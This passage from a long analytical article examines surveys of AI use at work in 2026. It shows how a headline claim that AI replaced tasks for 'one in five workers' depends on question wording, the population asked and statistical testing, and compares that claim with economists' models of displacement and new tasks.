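- service, such as food preparation, cleaning and security
- trades, production and transport

The occupation groups had between 49 and 207 people. At the 90% confidence level Epoch AI uses, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points in the smallest group and 6 in the largest. Epoch AI advises treating the results as a sign of large differences between occupations, not as precise levels. About 9% of respondents described their occupation in their own words, and Epoch AI sorted these answers with a language model, then checked them by hand. It reports that the overall pattern doesn't depend on this sorting.

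A breakdown like this can show whether employers pay for AI more often in some occupations than in others, but not whether paying makes people use it more, because everyone in it already used AI for work and the March survey questioned people only once. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the same workers from before their employer bought subscriptions until some time afterward, or an employer would have to give subscriptions to some workers at random.

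### How the wording and the time period change the result

Results from other 2026 surveys range from 13% to 65% for what sounds like the same thing, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions at different times.

The survey most similar to Ipsos's is by Edison Research at SSRS. In February, it found that 52% of adults had used at least one of the major AI platforms in the past week. Both surveys use randomly recruited panels, and Edison interviews people by phone if they don't use the internet or prefer not to answer online. With samples of about 1,000 and 2,000 people, the two-point difference from Ipsos's 50% could easily be chance.

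The two surveys agree less well on individual services. *Half of Americans Using AI Chat on Weekly Basis* (2026), the release from Edison Research at SSRS, puts ChatGPT at 36%, Gemini at 26% and Copilot at 14%, each three to five points above Ipsos's results. The gaps for ChatGPT and Gemini are a little larger than chance would normally produce, and the reason isn't clear. PPC Land reports that Edison didn't include Meta AI in its list until March 10, but that should have made its overall figure slightly lower, if anything.

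*Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that the weekly figure had risen thirteen points to 65% by May. Chance could explain at most about five of those points, so usage did grow. Gemini grew the most of any service, from 25% to 38%, though some of that increase may again be people who saw it in Google Search. Either way, the "half of adults" figure was out of date within about two months of the press coverage.

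Pew Research Center's February survey shows how much wording matters. In it, 49% of adults said they ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. That is slightly lower than the weekly figures, though it should be higher, since everyone who used a chatbot last week also uses one "ever". "Chatbot" is a narrower term than "AI service", and a list of names probably helps people remember services they wouldn't think of when answering a general question.

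Pew also asked the same people two questions about frequency in the same week. When asked how often they interact with artificial intelligence, 51% answered at least about once a day, compared with 24% when asked about chatbots. The change of wording cut the result by more than half.

Gallup has the longest-running figures on AI use at work. EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025) reproduces its question, "How often do you use artificial intelligence in your role", which has answers from daily to never. In August 2026, 16% of employees used AI daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Gallup counts all 53% as AI users, which probably includes employees who use it only twice a year.

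*Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the same three figures were 13%, 28% and 50% in February, closer to the date of the Ipsos survey. Pew's survey that month found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, compared with Gallup's 50%. Pew's figure is probably lower mainly because Gallup's term "artificial intelligence" covers more than chatbots.

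The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of working-age adults, comes close to isolating the effect of the time period a question covers. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of employed respondents said yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). When the question was limited to the past week, the figure for the same quarter was six points lower, at 39.2%, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* (The FRED Blog, 2026). *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month.

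| Survey | What workers reported | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | AI in their role, daily | 16% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | AI in their role, a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Chatbots for tasks at work, ever | 38% |
| The FRED Blog, second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI for work, in the past week | 39% |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | Generative AI for their job, no period given | 45% |
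| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | AI for their work, at least once a month | 45% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | AI in their role, a few times a year or more | 53% |

The surveys also differ slightly in whom they count as workers. Gallup includes only people who work for organizations, Lazer and colleagues include the self-employed and gig workers, and the Real-Time Population Survey excludes people over 64. Even so, the share who used AI for work in the past week falls, as expected, between Gallup's figures for use a few times a week and use a few times a year.

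Almost all of these figures count people, which can overstate how much of the working week involves AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which also measures hours, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but workers used it in only 6.3% of all work hours.

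## Working out whom "one in five" refers to

Ipsos's topline gives the base for the question about task replacement as "If used AI in BZS1 and employed". BZS1 is the survey's first question, about AI use in the past week, so only employed respondents who had used AI that week saw the question about task replacement.

Of the 719 people who met both conditions, 20% reported task replacement, 74% said no and 6% weren't sure. For task creation, 15% said yes, 79% said no and 6% weren't sure.

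The version of the topline that Ipsos published in April has the same base note, so Ipsos did not add the note later to clear up a misunderstanding.

### How the same answers give 20% and 27%

The 20% and the 27% in Epoch AI's report come from the same question in the same week of March, so the difference doesn't show a rise in task replacement. For the 27%, Epoch AI counted only the 373 work users and left out the other employed AI users, most of whom had used AI mainly for personal purposes. The percentage is higher because people who use AI a lot for work are more likely to have handed part of their work to it.

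Converting the percentages into people shows how the two figures fit together:

- 20% of 719 employed AI users is about 144 people.
- 27% of 373 work users is about 101 people.
- The remaining 43 or so must be among the 346 employed AI users who were not work users.

About 12% of those 346 people, or one in eight, therefore reported task replacement. The figure of 43 is approximate. Rounding in the published percentages means it could be from about 38 to 49, and the percentages are weighted while the group sizes are not. Epoch AI also removed some respondents whom Ipsos kept.

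People who used AI mostly for personal purposes could still say it now does part of their job. Some of them had also used it for work that week, and the question about task replacement wasn't limited to the past week. A teacher who makes worksheets with ChatGPT all year might have used it only for recipes in the first week of March.

For the July survey, Ipsos (2026) split personal use into "mostly" and "only", and asked the people who chose "mostly" about their work tasks too. In July, 469 of 1,103 employed adults (43%) had used AI at least partly for work, according to Epoch AI. The 373 work users in March were probably around 29% of employed respondents, but that count includes only people whose use was at least half for work. Some of the difference between 29% and 43% comes from the wider definition, and work use may not have grown.

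The two figures for task creation fit together in the same way. About 108 of the 719 employed AI users said yes, including about 78 of the 373 work users. That leaves about 30 of the other 346, or 9%.

### Estimating the share of all workers

Most people who hear "one in five workers" will take it to mean one in five of all workers. Readers have to estimate the share of all workers, because neither Epoch AI's data page nor the topline shows how many March respondents had a job.

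The July survey offers a reasonable substitute. Ipsos drew that sample from the same panel, and 1,106 of the 1,747 adults it screened had a job. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. 1,106 divided by 1,747 is 63.3%.
2. 63.3% of the 2,021 people in the March survey is about 1,280 employed people.
3. 144 divided by 1,280 is about 11%.

About one in nine employed adults reported task replacement in March, a little over half the share in the headlines. Neither Ipsos nor Epoch AI has published this estimate. It implies that 56% of employed respondents had used AI that week, and that about 560 employed people never saw the question.

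The estimate assumes that the employment rate in the March sample was the same as in July's. The national rate barely changed between the two surveys. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share of the population with a job at 59.2% in March and, in *Employment Situation Summary Table A*, at 58.9% in July. The official rate is probably lower than the survey's partly because it includes 16- and 17-year-olds, most of whom don't work.

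Another survey from the same panel gives a similar employment rate. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), conducted in June, screened 2,022 people aged 18 to 75, of whom 1,309 (65%) had a job. Including people over 75 would lower that share a little.

The calculation also mixes a weighted percentage with unweighted counts. This should make little difference, because AI users were 51% of respondents before weighting and 50% after.

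A more important assumption is that none of the roughly 560 employed people who weren't asked would have said yes, though some probably would have. The table shows how the estimate changes with the employment rate and the share of these people who would have said yes.

| Employment rate in the March sample | Employed respondents | If none of those not asked would say yes | If 5% would | If 10% would |
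|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,112 | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| 59.2% (official rate, March) | 1,196 | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| 63.3% (July survey) | 1,280 | 11% | 13% | 16% |
| 70% | 1,415 | 10% | 13% | 15% |

The 55% row is there in case Ipsos defined "employed" more narrowly in March, for example by leaving out the self-employed. The choice of employment rate changes the estimate by only a point or two in either direction, and sampling error could change the 11% by about as much.

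The answers that people who weren't asked would have given matter more, but it is hard to see how they could bring the figure up to 20%. Employed people who hadn't used AI that week would have to report task replacement as often as those who had. Only about 12% of employed AI users who weren't work users reported it, and people who hadn't used any AI service were surely even less likely to have handed work to one. If at most 12% of them would have reported it, the share of all employed adults would be at most about 17%. The true figure is probably much closer to 11%.

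### People the question missed

Some workers use AI regularly but not every week. In the Groundwork survey, 29% of employed people said they use AI at work at least a few times a week, 10% a few times a month, 23% rarely and 36% never, according to Ipsos. A bookkeeper who uses AI to draft a commentary on the accounts at the end of each month would have missed the March question, unless they also used AI for something else that week.

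This group probably doesn't change the result much. Suppose half of the people who use AI at work a few times a month hadn't used it in the week of the survey, and a fifth of those would have reported task replacement (both fractions are guesses). That would add one percentage point to the 11%. People who rarely use AI at work might add a little more, but few of them are likely to have given it a regular part of their job.

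A bigger gap may be workers whose employer has given part of their work to an AI system that they don't use themselves. If a call center's software now answers the simple calls and passes the difficult ones to staff, the employees have lost part of their job to AI. But Ipsos wouldn't have asked about that loss if they never open ChatGPT or anything similar.

An employee who did use ChatGPT at home would have seen the question but might still have answered no. The question was about parts of the job "that an AI service now does for you", which sounds like a tool you use yourself, and the services Ipsos listed at the start were mostly well-known chatbots. The March survey can't show how common this situation is.

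The July survey partly closed this gap. Ipsos asked all employed respondents, whether or not they used AI, the question behind Epoch AI's other "one in five", which was about work that used to go to coworkers or contractors.

The base excluded people without a job, and anyone who had lost a job to AI and found another would have answered about the new one. The same problem affects freelancers. A translator who loses one client to AI but keeps the rest still counts as employed, even though AI now does the work for that client.

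There is some evidence that people without jobs would have given gloomier answers. Groundwork Collaborative, which commissioned the June survey, reports that 41% of unemployed workers felt AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of employed workers. For a "very negative" effect, the figures were 17% and 8%. This doesn't show that any of them lost a job because of AI. Unemployed people may come from different occupations or simply be more pessimistic about their line of work.

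All of these omissions lower the estimate. If respondents answered accurately, 11% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of how many people had lost some work to AI by March.

### "Employed" or "full-time"

The phrase "full-time workers" comes from the NBC News story. A reformatted copy of the story, NBC News Clone's *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S*, describes the 20% as full-time in both the headline and the text. Ipsos uses "employed" in its topline and press release and doesn't mention full-time work in either.

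Ipsos could have separated full-time from part-time workers, because its *Panel Book* (2026) lists full-time, part-time and self-employed status among the information it holds on panel members. But the March documents don't define "employed" or give any result for full-time workers alone.

In both later surveys, "employed" includes part-timers. In July, Ipsos counted anyone who worked full time or part time, for an organization or for themselves, with 35 hours a week separating full time from part time. For October, Epoch AI took employment status from the panel profile. The March survey probably did the same, though the March files don't confirm it.

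The margin of error in NBC's story, 2.5 percentage points, fits both readings. It is the margin at 90% confidence for a result of 20% among all 719 employed AI users. In NBC News Clone's text, however, the margin applies to the 15% who had new tasks. It would then fit a group of about 550 people, a plausible number of full-time workers among the 719. Epoch AI may have given NBC a separate calculation for full-time workers, or the reporter may have taken "employed" to mean full-time.

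The label makes much less difference than leaving out the condition about AI use. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), 156.8 million people were at work in October. About 22.5 million of them (14%) usually worked part time for reasons such as study or family, and another 4.3 million included some part-timers who wanted more hours.

Suppose 14% of the 719 employed AI users, or about 100 people, worked part time. If none of them had reported task replacement, the share among full-time workers would be 23%. If 30% of them had, it would be 18%. Calling the group "full-time" therefore probably shifts the figure by no more than about three points, while omitting "who used AI in the past week" makes a share of roughly 11% appear to be 20%.

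### Stating the finding correctly

The published March documents don't support a figure for full-time workers. For the other groups, these sentences are accurate:

- **Employed AI users:** In March 2026, 20% of employed US adults who had used an AI service in the past week said that AI now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves, and 15% said they had started new tasks that they wouldn't have done without AI.
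- **Work users:** Among employed US adults who had used AI in the past week at least as much for work as for personal purposes, 27% said that AI had taken over some of their tasks and 21% said that they had started new ones because of it.
- **All employed adults:** An estimated 11% of employed US adults had used AI in the past week and said that it now does parts of their job, and an estimated 8% had used it and said that they had started new tasks because of it.

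## Comparing tasks taken over with tasks created

The share of people who said yes was 20% for task replacement and 15% for task creation. This five-percentage-point difference depends heavily on what people took the questions to mean.

### What people could have meant by yes

Ipsos first asked people whether there were "parts of your job that you used to do yourself" and that AI "now does for you". It then asked whether they had started any "new tasks at work" that they would not have taken on if they hadn't had AI.

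The question set no minimum size for "parts of your job", but some people who had handed only small tasks to AI probably answered no, because a task like writing an email subject line doesn't feel like part of a job.

"Does for you" is harder to apply. Suppose a manager who used to receive long reports now reads a one-page summary that Copilot writes. In Epoch AI's nearly identical example of task automation, an employee uses AI to summarize a document they would ordinarily have read. A yes seems right if the manager used to read the reports, but not if they sat unopened, because then AI hasn't replaced anything.

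Suppose a fundraiser has ChatGPT write the first draft of each grant application and then spends an hour rewriting it. The fundraiser could honestly say that AI now does part of the job, if they count drafting as its own part, or that they still do the work with AI's help, if they count writing applications as one part.

The second case is probably closer to how most people use AI at work. Google mapped AI use to more than 800 occupations and 4,000 tasks, and found that use at work was "overwhelmingly collaborative", with AI rarely completing a whole task. Many respondents therefore had to decide for themselves how much help counts as AI doing something for them.

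The phrase "used to do yourself" excludes work that a colleague used to do. It also excludes meeting minutes for someone who started a job last year and has had AI write them since the first day. The question has no start date. By contrast, when a columnist for Fortune (2026) had YouGov survey employed adults about AI and job changes, each question began "Since 2023".

The question about new tasks is ambiguous in other ways. A task may be new to someone because they lacked the skill for it, as in Epoch AI's example of task augmentation, a data analysis that would ordinarily require knowing how to code. They may also have had the skill but not the time, or the task may exist only because of AI, as with checking a chatbot's answers before they go to customers.

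Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found this last kind of new task in Denmark, where they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. The new tasks that workers described included drafting with AI, reviewing the quality of its output and writing policies on how colleagues may use it. Someone who now has to correct a chatbot's mistakes could truthfully report a new task, even though they may not welcome it.

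Doing more of the same work doesn't count as a new task. An accountant who can take on 30 clients instead of 25 because AI drafts the letters would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. In its press release, Ipsos said the 15% had taken on "new responsibilities", which is a bit stronger than what it asked. That phrase suggests work an employer expects, but respondents could also have counted a task they had only tried out.

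A single change can also lead a worker to answer yes to both questions. A bookkeeper who used to type in invoices and now checks the entries an AI service makes has lost one task and gained another, though both tasks involve the same invoices.

For each question, 6% of employed AI users weren't sure. That is about 43 people, slightly more than the 36 or so who make up the gap between 20% for replacement and 15% for creation. The order would flip, to 21% for creation and 20% for replacement, if everyone unsure about new tasks had some and nobody unsure about replacement had lost any, but that is very unlikely. If the unsure people resembled everyone else, the figures would be about 21% for replacement and 16% for creation, and the gap would hardly change.

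Epoch AI notes that it did not collect detailed examples of the tasks people had in mind, so nobody can check how the fundraisers answered.

### How many people said yes to both

Epoch AI's report doesn't give the share of work users who reported both task replacement and task creation, but readers can estimate it from two other findings. Most of the 27% who reported replacement had not taken on new tasks, and nearly half of the 21% who reported creation had not had any tasks replaced.

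About 10% reported only new tasks, which is nearly half of the 21% who reported any. The other 11% must have reported both new tasks and replacement. Subtracting them from the 27% who reported replacement leaves 16% who reported only replacement.

| Answer | Share of work users (approximate) | People out of 373 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Task replacement only | 16% | 60 |
| Both | 11% | 41 |
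| Task creation only | 10% | 37 |
| Neither, including "not sure" | 63% | 235 |

I reconstructed these figures, which Epoch AI has not published in this form, but they can't be far off. If fewer than half of the 21% reported only new tasks, the overlap must be above 10.5%. If most of the 27% reported only replacement, it must be below 13.5%. The upper end is less likely because it would leave about eight of the 21 percentage points for people who reported only new tasks, and "nearly half" would be an odd way to describe that share.

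The overlap is larger than it would be if the two answers were unrelated, when about 6% of work users (27% of 21%) would have said yes to both. Roughly 41% of those who reported replacement also reported new tasks, compared with about 14% of other work users.

The most likely reason is that some people use AI for much more of their work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what spending on AI measures, found a similar pattern. Respondents who used an AI agent for more kinds of work were more likely to say that it had enabled work they would not otherwise have done. They also named more colleagues who would otherwise have been involved in the work.

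Of the roughly 138 work users who reported any change, about three in ten said AI had both taken over some of their tasks and created new ones, so the two groups overlap.

### Testing the gap

Among work users, the 95% range is about 22% to 32% for replacement and 17% to 25% for creation. Checking whether these ranges overlap, as they do, is too pessimistic a way to judge whether the gap could be due to chance, because it treats the two results as if they came from separate groups of people.

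The right test is a paired one, which looks at each person's two answers together. Anyone who said yes to both, or to neither, adds nothing to the gap. It comes entirely from the people who reported one change without the other. If $a$ is the share who reported only replacement and $b$ is the share who reported only creation, the gap is $a-b$, and its margin of error is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}$$

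For work users, $a$ is about 0.16, $b$ about 0.10 and $n$ is 373:

1. The two shares add up to 0.26, and the square of their difference is 0.0036, which leaves 0.2564.
2. Dividing by 373 and taking the square root gives 0.0262, or 2.6 percentage points.
3. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points at 95% confidence.

The six-point gap therefore has a range of roughly 1 to 11 points, so it narrowly exceeds sampling error. Treating the answers as two separate samples would have given a margin of 6.1 points, which would have put the gap within sampling error.

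The gap is close enough to its margin of error for rounding to matter. Before rounding, the published 27% and 21% could have been 26.5% and 21.5%, which would make the gap five points and its margin of error about 5.2. That gap would still be statistically significant at the 90% confidence level that Epoch AI uses.

The result is firmer for all 719 employed AI users. The published results don't show how many people in this larger group said yes to both questions, but they include at least the 41 or so work users who did, about 6% of the group. The margin for the five-point gap is therefore at most about 3.5 points, which puts the gap between roughly 1.5 and 8.5 points. Even if rounding has exaggerated the gap by a full point, it still exceeds the margin.

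These calculations give everyone equal weight. An exact version is possible with the individual responses that Epoch AI has put online. Give each person a score $d_i$ of 1 for replacement only, −1 for creation only and 0 otherwise. The gap is the weighted average of the scores, $\bar{d}$, and the variance formula that Epoch AI publishes for a single percentage works for it too:

$$\hat{V}(\bar{d}) = \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \left[w_i\,(d_i-\bar{d})\right]^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

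The margin is $z$ times the square root of this. The weights in the March survey are nearly equal, so the exact answer should be close to the approximate one.

So if Ipsos put these questions to all employed AI users, more would quite likely report replacement than creation. But the test can't rule out that the first question was easier to say yes to. A half-finished draft might be enough for a yes to the first question, while a yes to the second required something new that the person could point to. If Ipsos had asked only about work that AI now does entirely by itself, the first figure would surely have been lower, and the gap might have disappeared.

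### Counting people is not counting work

Each yes counts once, however much work it stands for. Take 100 employed AI users who match the survey's percentages, and suppose that the tasks they handed over were small and the ones they started were larger. (The hours here are invented.)

| Change | People | Hours a week for each | Effect on the group's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handed tasks to AI | 20 | 1 | 20 hours less |
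| Started new tasks | 15 | 2 | 30 hours more |

More people reported tasks taken over than new tasks, yet the group has ten more hours of work each week than before. Its members might work longer, drop other work or persuade their employer to hire someone. If the 20 people had handed over three hours each, the group would have 30 fewer hours of work each week than before. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

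Overall, the new tasks add more work than AI takes away if they average more than about 1.33 times as many hours per person as the tasks AI replaced (20 divided by 15). For work users, the threshold is about 1.29 (27 divided by 21). These thresholds aren't high, but the March survey can't show whether the new tasks exceed them.

The 16% who reported only replacement also don't necessarily have less to do. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users moved the time they saved to other tasks in their job. For example, a nurse might spend less time on notes and more with patients. Seeing patients is not a new task, so the nurse would report that AI had replaced a task but not created one, despite being just as busy.

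Counting hours also misses that some tasks matter more to a person's pay than others. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Both technologies automate some of the work, but word processors left the writers' skill at crafting stories as valuable as ever, while AI threatens to make it less valuable. A screenwriter who has handed over formatting and one who has handed over plotting would both count as a yes in the survey, though only the second has much reason to worry about pay.

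Ipsos also did not ask whether the changes had lasted. An employee who reported a new task might have tried it only once, in January. Another who let AI handle customer complaints in March might have taken them back in April.

### What economists mean by displacement and new tasks

A well-known economic model also compares tasks lost with tasks gained, which is probably one reason the survey's two questions seem like a natural pair. In this model, automation has a displacement effect because machines take over tasks people used to do. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines have a reinstatement effect because they bring people back into production. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the model to attribute slower US employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower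 productivity growth.

Productivity belongs in the model because cheaper production lets an economy produce more, and some of the extra output needs people. In a simplified form, total pay is the share of output that goes to workers, $s$, multiplied by total output, $Y$:

$$\text{total pay} = s \times Y$$

Displacement lowers $s$, and new tasks raise it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that workers receive 60% of an output of 100, so their total pay is 60. Machines then take over tasks that account for five percentage points of that share, and new tasks add back three, which leaves workers with 58%. If output has also risen to 104, their total pay is 0.58 times 104, or about 60.3, which is slightly more than before even though displacement was larger than reinstatement. If output has risen only to 102, their total pay is about 59.2, which is slightly less than before.

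To use this model, a researcher needs the value of the tasks machines took over, the value of the new tasks and the change in output. The figures also have to cover whole industries, including people who lost their jobs and those hired because of the technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes in tasks from industry-level data and did not get any of their figures by asking workers.

The March survey provides very little of this information. Its two questions give the share of employed AI users who had experienced at least one change of each kind, but they don't give values or measure output. They also miss most people who don't use AI themselves, though Humlum and Vestergaard found that some workers who had never used a chatbot had new tasks because of AI. The questions don't cover entirely new jobs either. The YouGov survey for Fortune did ask people whether they had found a job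 that did not exist before AI, such as labeling data.

The replacement question comes fairly close to measuring displacement, at least for people who no longer do the task at all. The creation question is further from reinstatement, because "new" means different things in each. Acemoglu and colleagues separate tasks that are genuinely new from those that are only new to the person doing them. Their example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through a fingertip. Before it, someone had to draw blood, a laboratory had to analyze it and a doctor or nurse had to interpret the result. The clip allowed a medical technician to get a reading in seconds, but measuring blood oxygen was not a new task. They call the clip an expertise-leveling technology, because it lets the technician do more but creates new competition for the people who used to do the work.

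Epoch AI's example, data analysis that used to require coding, is much more like the pulse oximeter than like a new task. People who can code were already doing this kind of analysis. If a marketing assistant now does it with ChatGPT, the assistant has a new task and a data analyst somewhere may have less work. This counts as task creation in the survey, but for the economy as a whole it may be closer to moving a task from one person to another.

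This matters because new tasks have been important in the past. More than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to earlier research that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. They also warn against confusing new work, which calls for new expertise, with more of the same work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehousing and delivery, where the necessary skills were already common, so pay was low. Neither of Ipsos's questions can separate new work from more of the same work.

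### Three meanings of "augmentation"

Epoch AI's label for task creation, "task augmentation", adds to the confusion because economists call a technology labor-augmenting when it makes people better at tasks they already do. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of an electrician who swaps a manual wire stripper for an electric one and does the same task faster.

An office worker who writes the usual letters 30% faster with AI suggestions could reasonably say no to both of Ipsos's questions, because the worker still writes the letters and they aren't a new task. This is a textbook case of labor augmentation. The 74% who said AI had not taken over parts of their job and the 79% who said they had no new tasks probably include many such people.

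The meaning of "augments" also affects what the result implies about pay. In the framework of Acemoglu and colleagues, augmentation has an uncertain effect on earnings, because workers who produce more may push down the price of what they make. They consider new tasks the only kind of technological change that is clearly good for workers. An economist who reads that AI "augments" 21% of work users could easily think Epoch AI measured something it did not.

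Futurism's *Task Masters* uses "augmentation" in another sense, to mean workers becoming more productive through access to AI, and compares it with displacement using the 20% and 15% figures. That sense is close to the economists' meaning, but Ipsos did not ask about productivity, so the 15% can't measure it.

### Whether workers' reports are accurate

Everything so far depends on people having described their own work correctly. There are good reasons to be careful about this, though most of the evidence is about time and productivity, which Ipsos did not ask about in March.

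Workers who use AI tend to think well of it. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), about 95% of the software workers surveyed said it had made them more productive. The study warns that such answers are subjective and prone to optimism, and that people may give the answer they think sounds best.

Experiments that time people's work show more mixed results. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) randomly assigned AI tools to people doing design work and found a 20% improvement in time among those who completed the tasks. Participants also rated the work 16% easier with AI. But product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while designers saved time only on the most complex one. To say whether AI saves time in general, a designer would have to average over tasks where it did and tasks where it didn't.

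The same paper cites earlier experiments on programmers whose results range from a 55% cut in completion time, using tools from 2023, to the 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in 2025. The slowdown is more relevant here because the developers in that experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster at their own work, which they had just finished. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is probably out of date, but it's less clear that people have become better at judging their own speed.

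Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' survey answers to Danish government records of their earnings and hours. Many workers reported benefits, and in workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided both the tools and training, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' recorded hours and earnings had changed no differently from those of comparable non-users, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who reported large gains or new tasks.

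The workers could be right that their tasks changed even if there was no visible change in their hours or pay. Most said they had moved the saved time to other tasks, which would leave their hours unchanged, and employers don't automatically pay people more for finishing early. The records also run only to December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

The Danish survey also gives a rough comparison for the 15%. About 8% of chatbot users in workplaces with no employer initiative reported entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 17% where there was one. The Ipsos figure falls within that range, which suggests it is plausible, but the support is weak because the two surveys differ in country, year and occupations.

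People's answers to Ipsos were probably more accurate than their estimates of time saved would have been. People can tell whether they still write the meeting notes more easily than they can tell how many minutes a week AI saves them. The question about new tasks is harder to answer, because people have to imagine what they would have done without AI. Someone who learned to make charts with ChatGPT might have learned to make them in Excel anyway.

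Pride could also affect the two answers differently. People might underreport the tasks AI has taken over, because reporting them could make them feel replaceable, and overreport new tasks, because taking these on sounds impressive. If many people did this, the true gap between replacement and creation would be larger than five points. Worry about AI could have the opposite effect, by leading people to exaggerate what it has taken from them. The size of both effects is unknown. People tend to be franker in an online questionnaire than with an interviewer, which should reduce the effect of pride.

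### What better questions would ask

Several recent studies have used questions that avoid some of these problems. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) first asked people how many hours they actually worked, excluding breaks. Respondents then picked their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how AI had changed the weekly time they spent on each. A separate question asked about output on a scale where 100 meant no change and 120 meant 20% more. Researchers can therefore distinguish people who use AI to produce more from those who use it to work less.

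*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* limited its version of the task creation question to the past month, asking whether a tool had enabled work that people would otherwise not have done. Respondents could also report losing time because of a tool, and they estimated how much time they had lost to material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Dealing with such material is a new task that few people would think to mention. In their July survey, Epoch AI and Ipsos also asked more specific questions, naming tasks and asking how much of each one AI performed.

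| Missing from the March questions | A question that would help | Who has asked something similar |
|---|---|---|
| The period | Did this happen in the past month? | *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* |
| The amount of work | How many hours a week did the task take before, and how many now? | *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* |
| AI's share of the task | Does AI do some of it, most of it or all of it? | Epoch AI, in July |
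| The use of freed time | What do you do with the time you save? | Humlum and Vestergaard |
| The change in output | Do you produce more, less or the same? | *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* |
| Whether a new task is new to everyone | Did anyone do this task before you started doing it? | None of these studies |

The last question would be easy to add, and it would do the most to connect survey answers to the economists' model. Workers usually know whether a colleague or contractor used to do a task, though they may not know whether anyone in the economy already does it.

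Longer questionnaires take more of people's time, and estimates of hours are less reliable than yes-or-no answers. Researchers could also use records of what people type into chatbots, which don't depend on memory. But Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. A request to "make this shorter" could come from a lawyer or a florist, and the log doesn't show who used to do that task.

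## Asking about named tasks: the July 2026 survey and the later tracker

In July, Epoch AI and Ipsos replaced the vague phrase "parts of your job" with ten named tasks and asked about each separately. Ipsos interviewed people from July 10 to 19. It screened 1,747 adults, found 1,106 with a job and removed three for poor-quality answers, which left 1,103 workers.

Epoch AI took the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. It chose common tasks in knowledge work, meaning work that consists mainly of handling information, and it used employment figures to decide which were common. They include analyzing data, reading work documents, maintaining records, and designing computer systems or software. Ipsos asked workers five things about the tasks:

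- whether they do any of the task with AI
- how large a share of the work AI does
- whether a coworker or contractor used to do that work
- whether the task now takes more or less time
- how heavily they edit the results

Naming tasks probably helps people remember using AI. Someone who would say no to a general question about their job might recall, when asked about reading documents, that Copilot now summarizes most of them. The results cover only these ten tasks, though. Epoch AI found some AI use in all of them, but the list leaves out the main work of a roofer or a bus driver, so the finding doesn't mean AI has reached every kind of work.

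### AI use by task

Of the people who design software at work, 57% use AI for it, the highest share for any of the ten tasks. The lowest was 25%, for maintaining records. The table shows these shares next to the share of workers who said AI had taken over work they or their team used to hand to someone else.

| Task | Use AI for it, among workers who do the task | AI took over work from a coworker or contractor, among all employed adults |
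|---|---|---|
| Designing computer systems or software | 57% | 5.3% or less |
| Analyzing data | 46% | 7.1% |
| Reading work documents | 39% | 5.7% |
| Maintaining records | 25% | 5.3% |

The two columns rank the tasks differently, partly because their percentages have different bases. Suppose 10% of workers design software and 60% maintain records (invented figures). Those who use AI to design software would then be 5.7% of all workers, and those who use it to maintain records would be 15%, even though AI use is more than twice as common among the software designers as among the people who maintain records.

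AI usually does only part of the task. It does most or all of the work for 10% of the people who design software, and the share is below 7% for each of the other tasks. About 47% of software designers use AI for a smaller part of the work, and 43% don't use it for that task at all.

Results for a less common task can be much less precise than those for the whole survey. If 110 respondents designed software, for example, the 57% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points at 95% confidence, and the 10% would represent 11 people.

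### Work that used to go to other people

Epoch AI headlined its August report on the July survey with the finding that 20% of employed adults now delegate work to AI instead of to other people. These respondents said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. They number about 221 of the 1,103 people, and the 95% range for the share is about 18% to 22%.

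Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.0 points for "the entire sample of adults", which is slightly misleading. That figure fits a result of 50% among the 1,103 employed adults. For all 1,747 adults Ipsos screened, the margin would be about 2.4 points.

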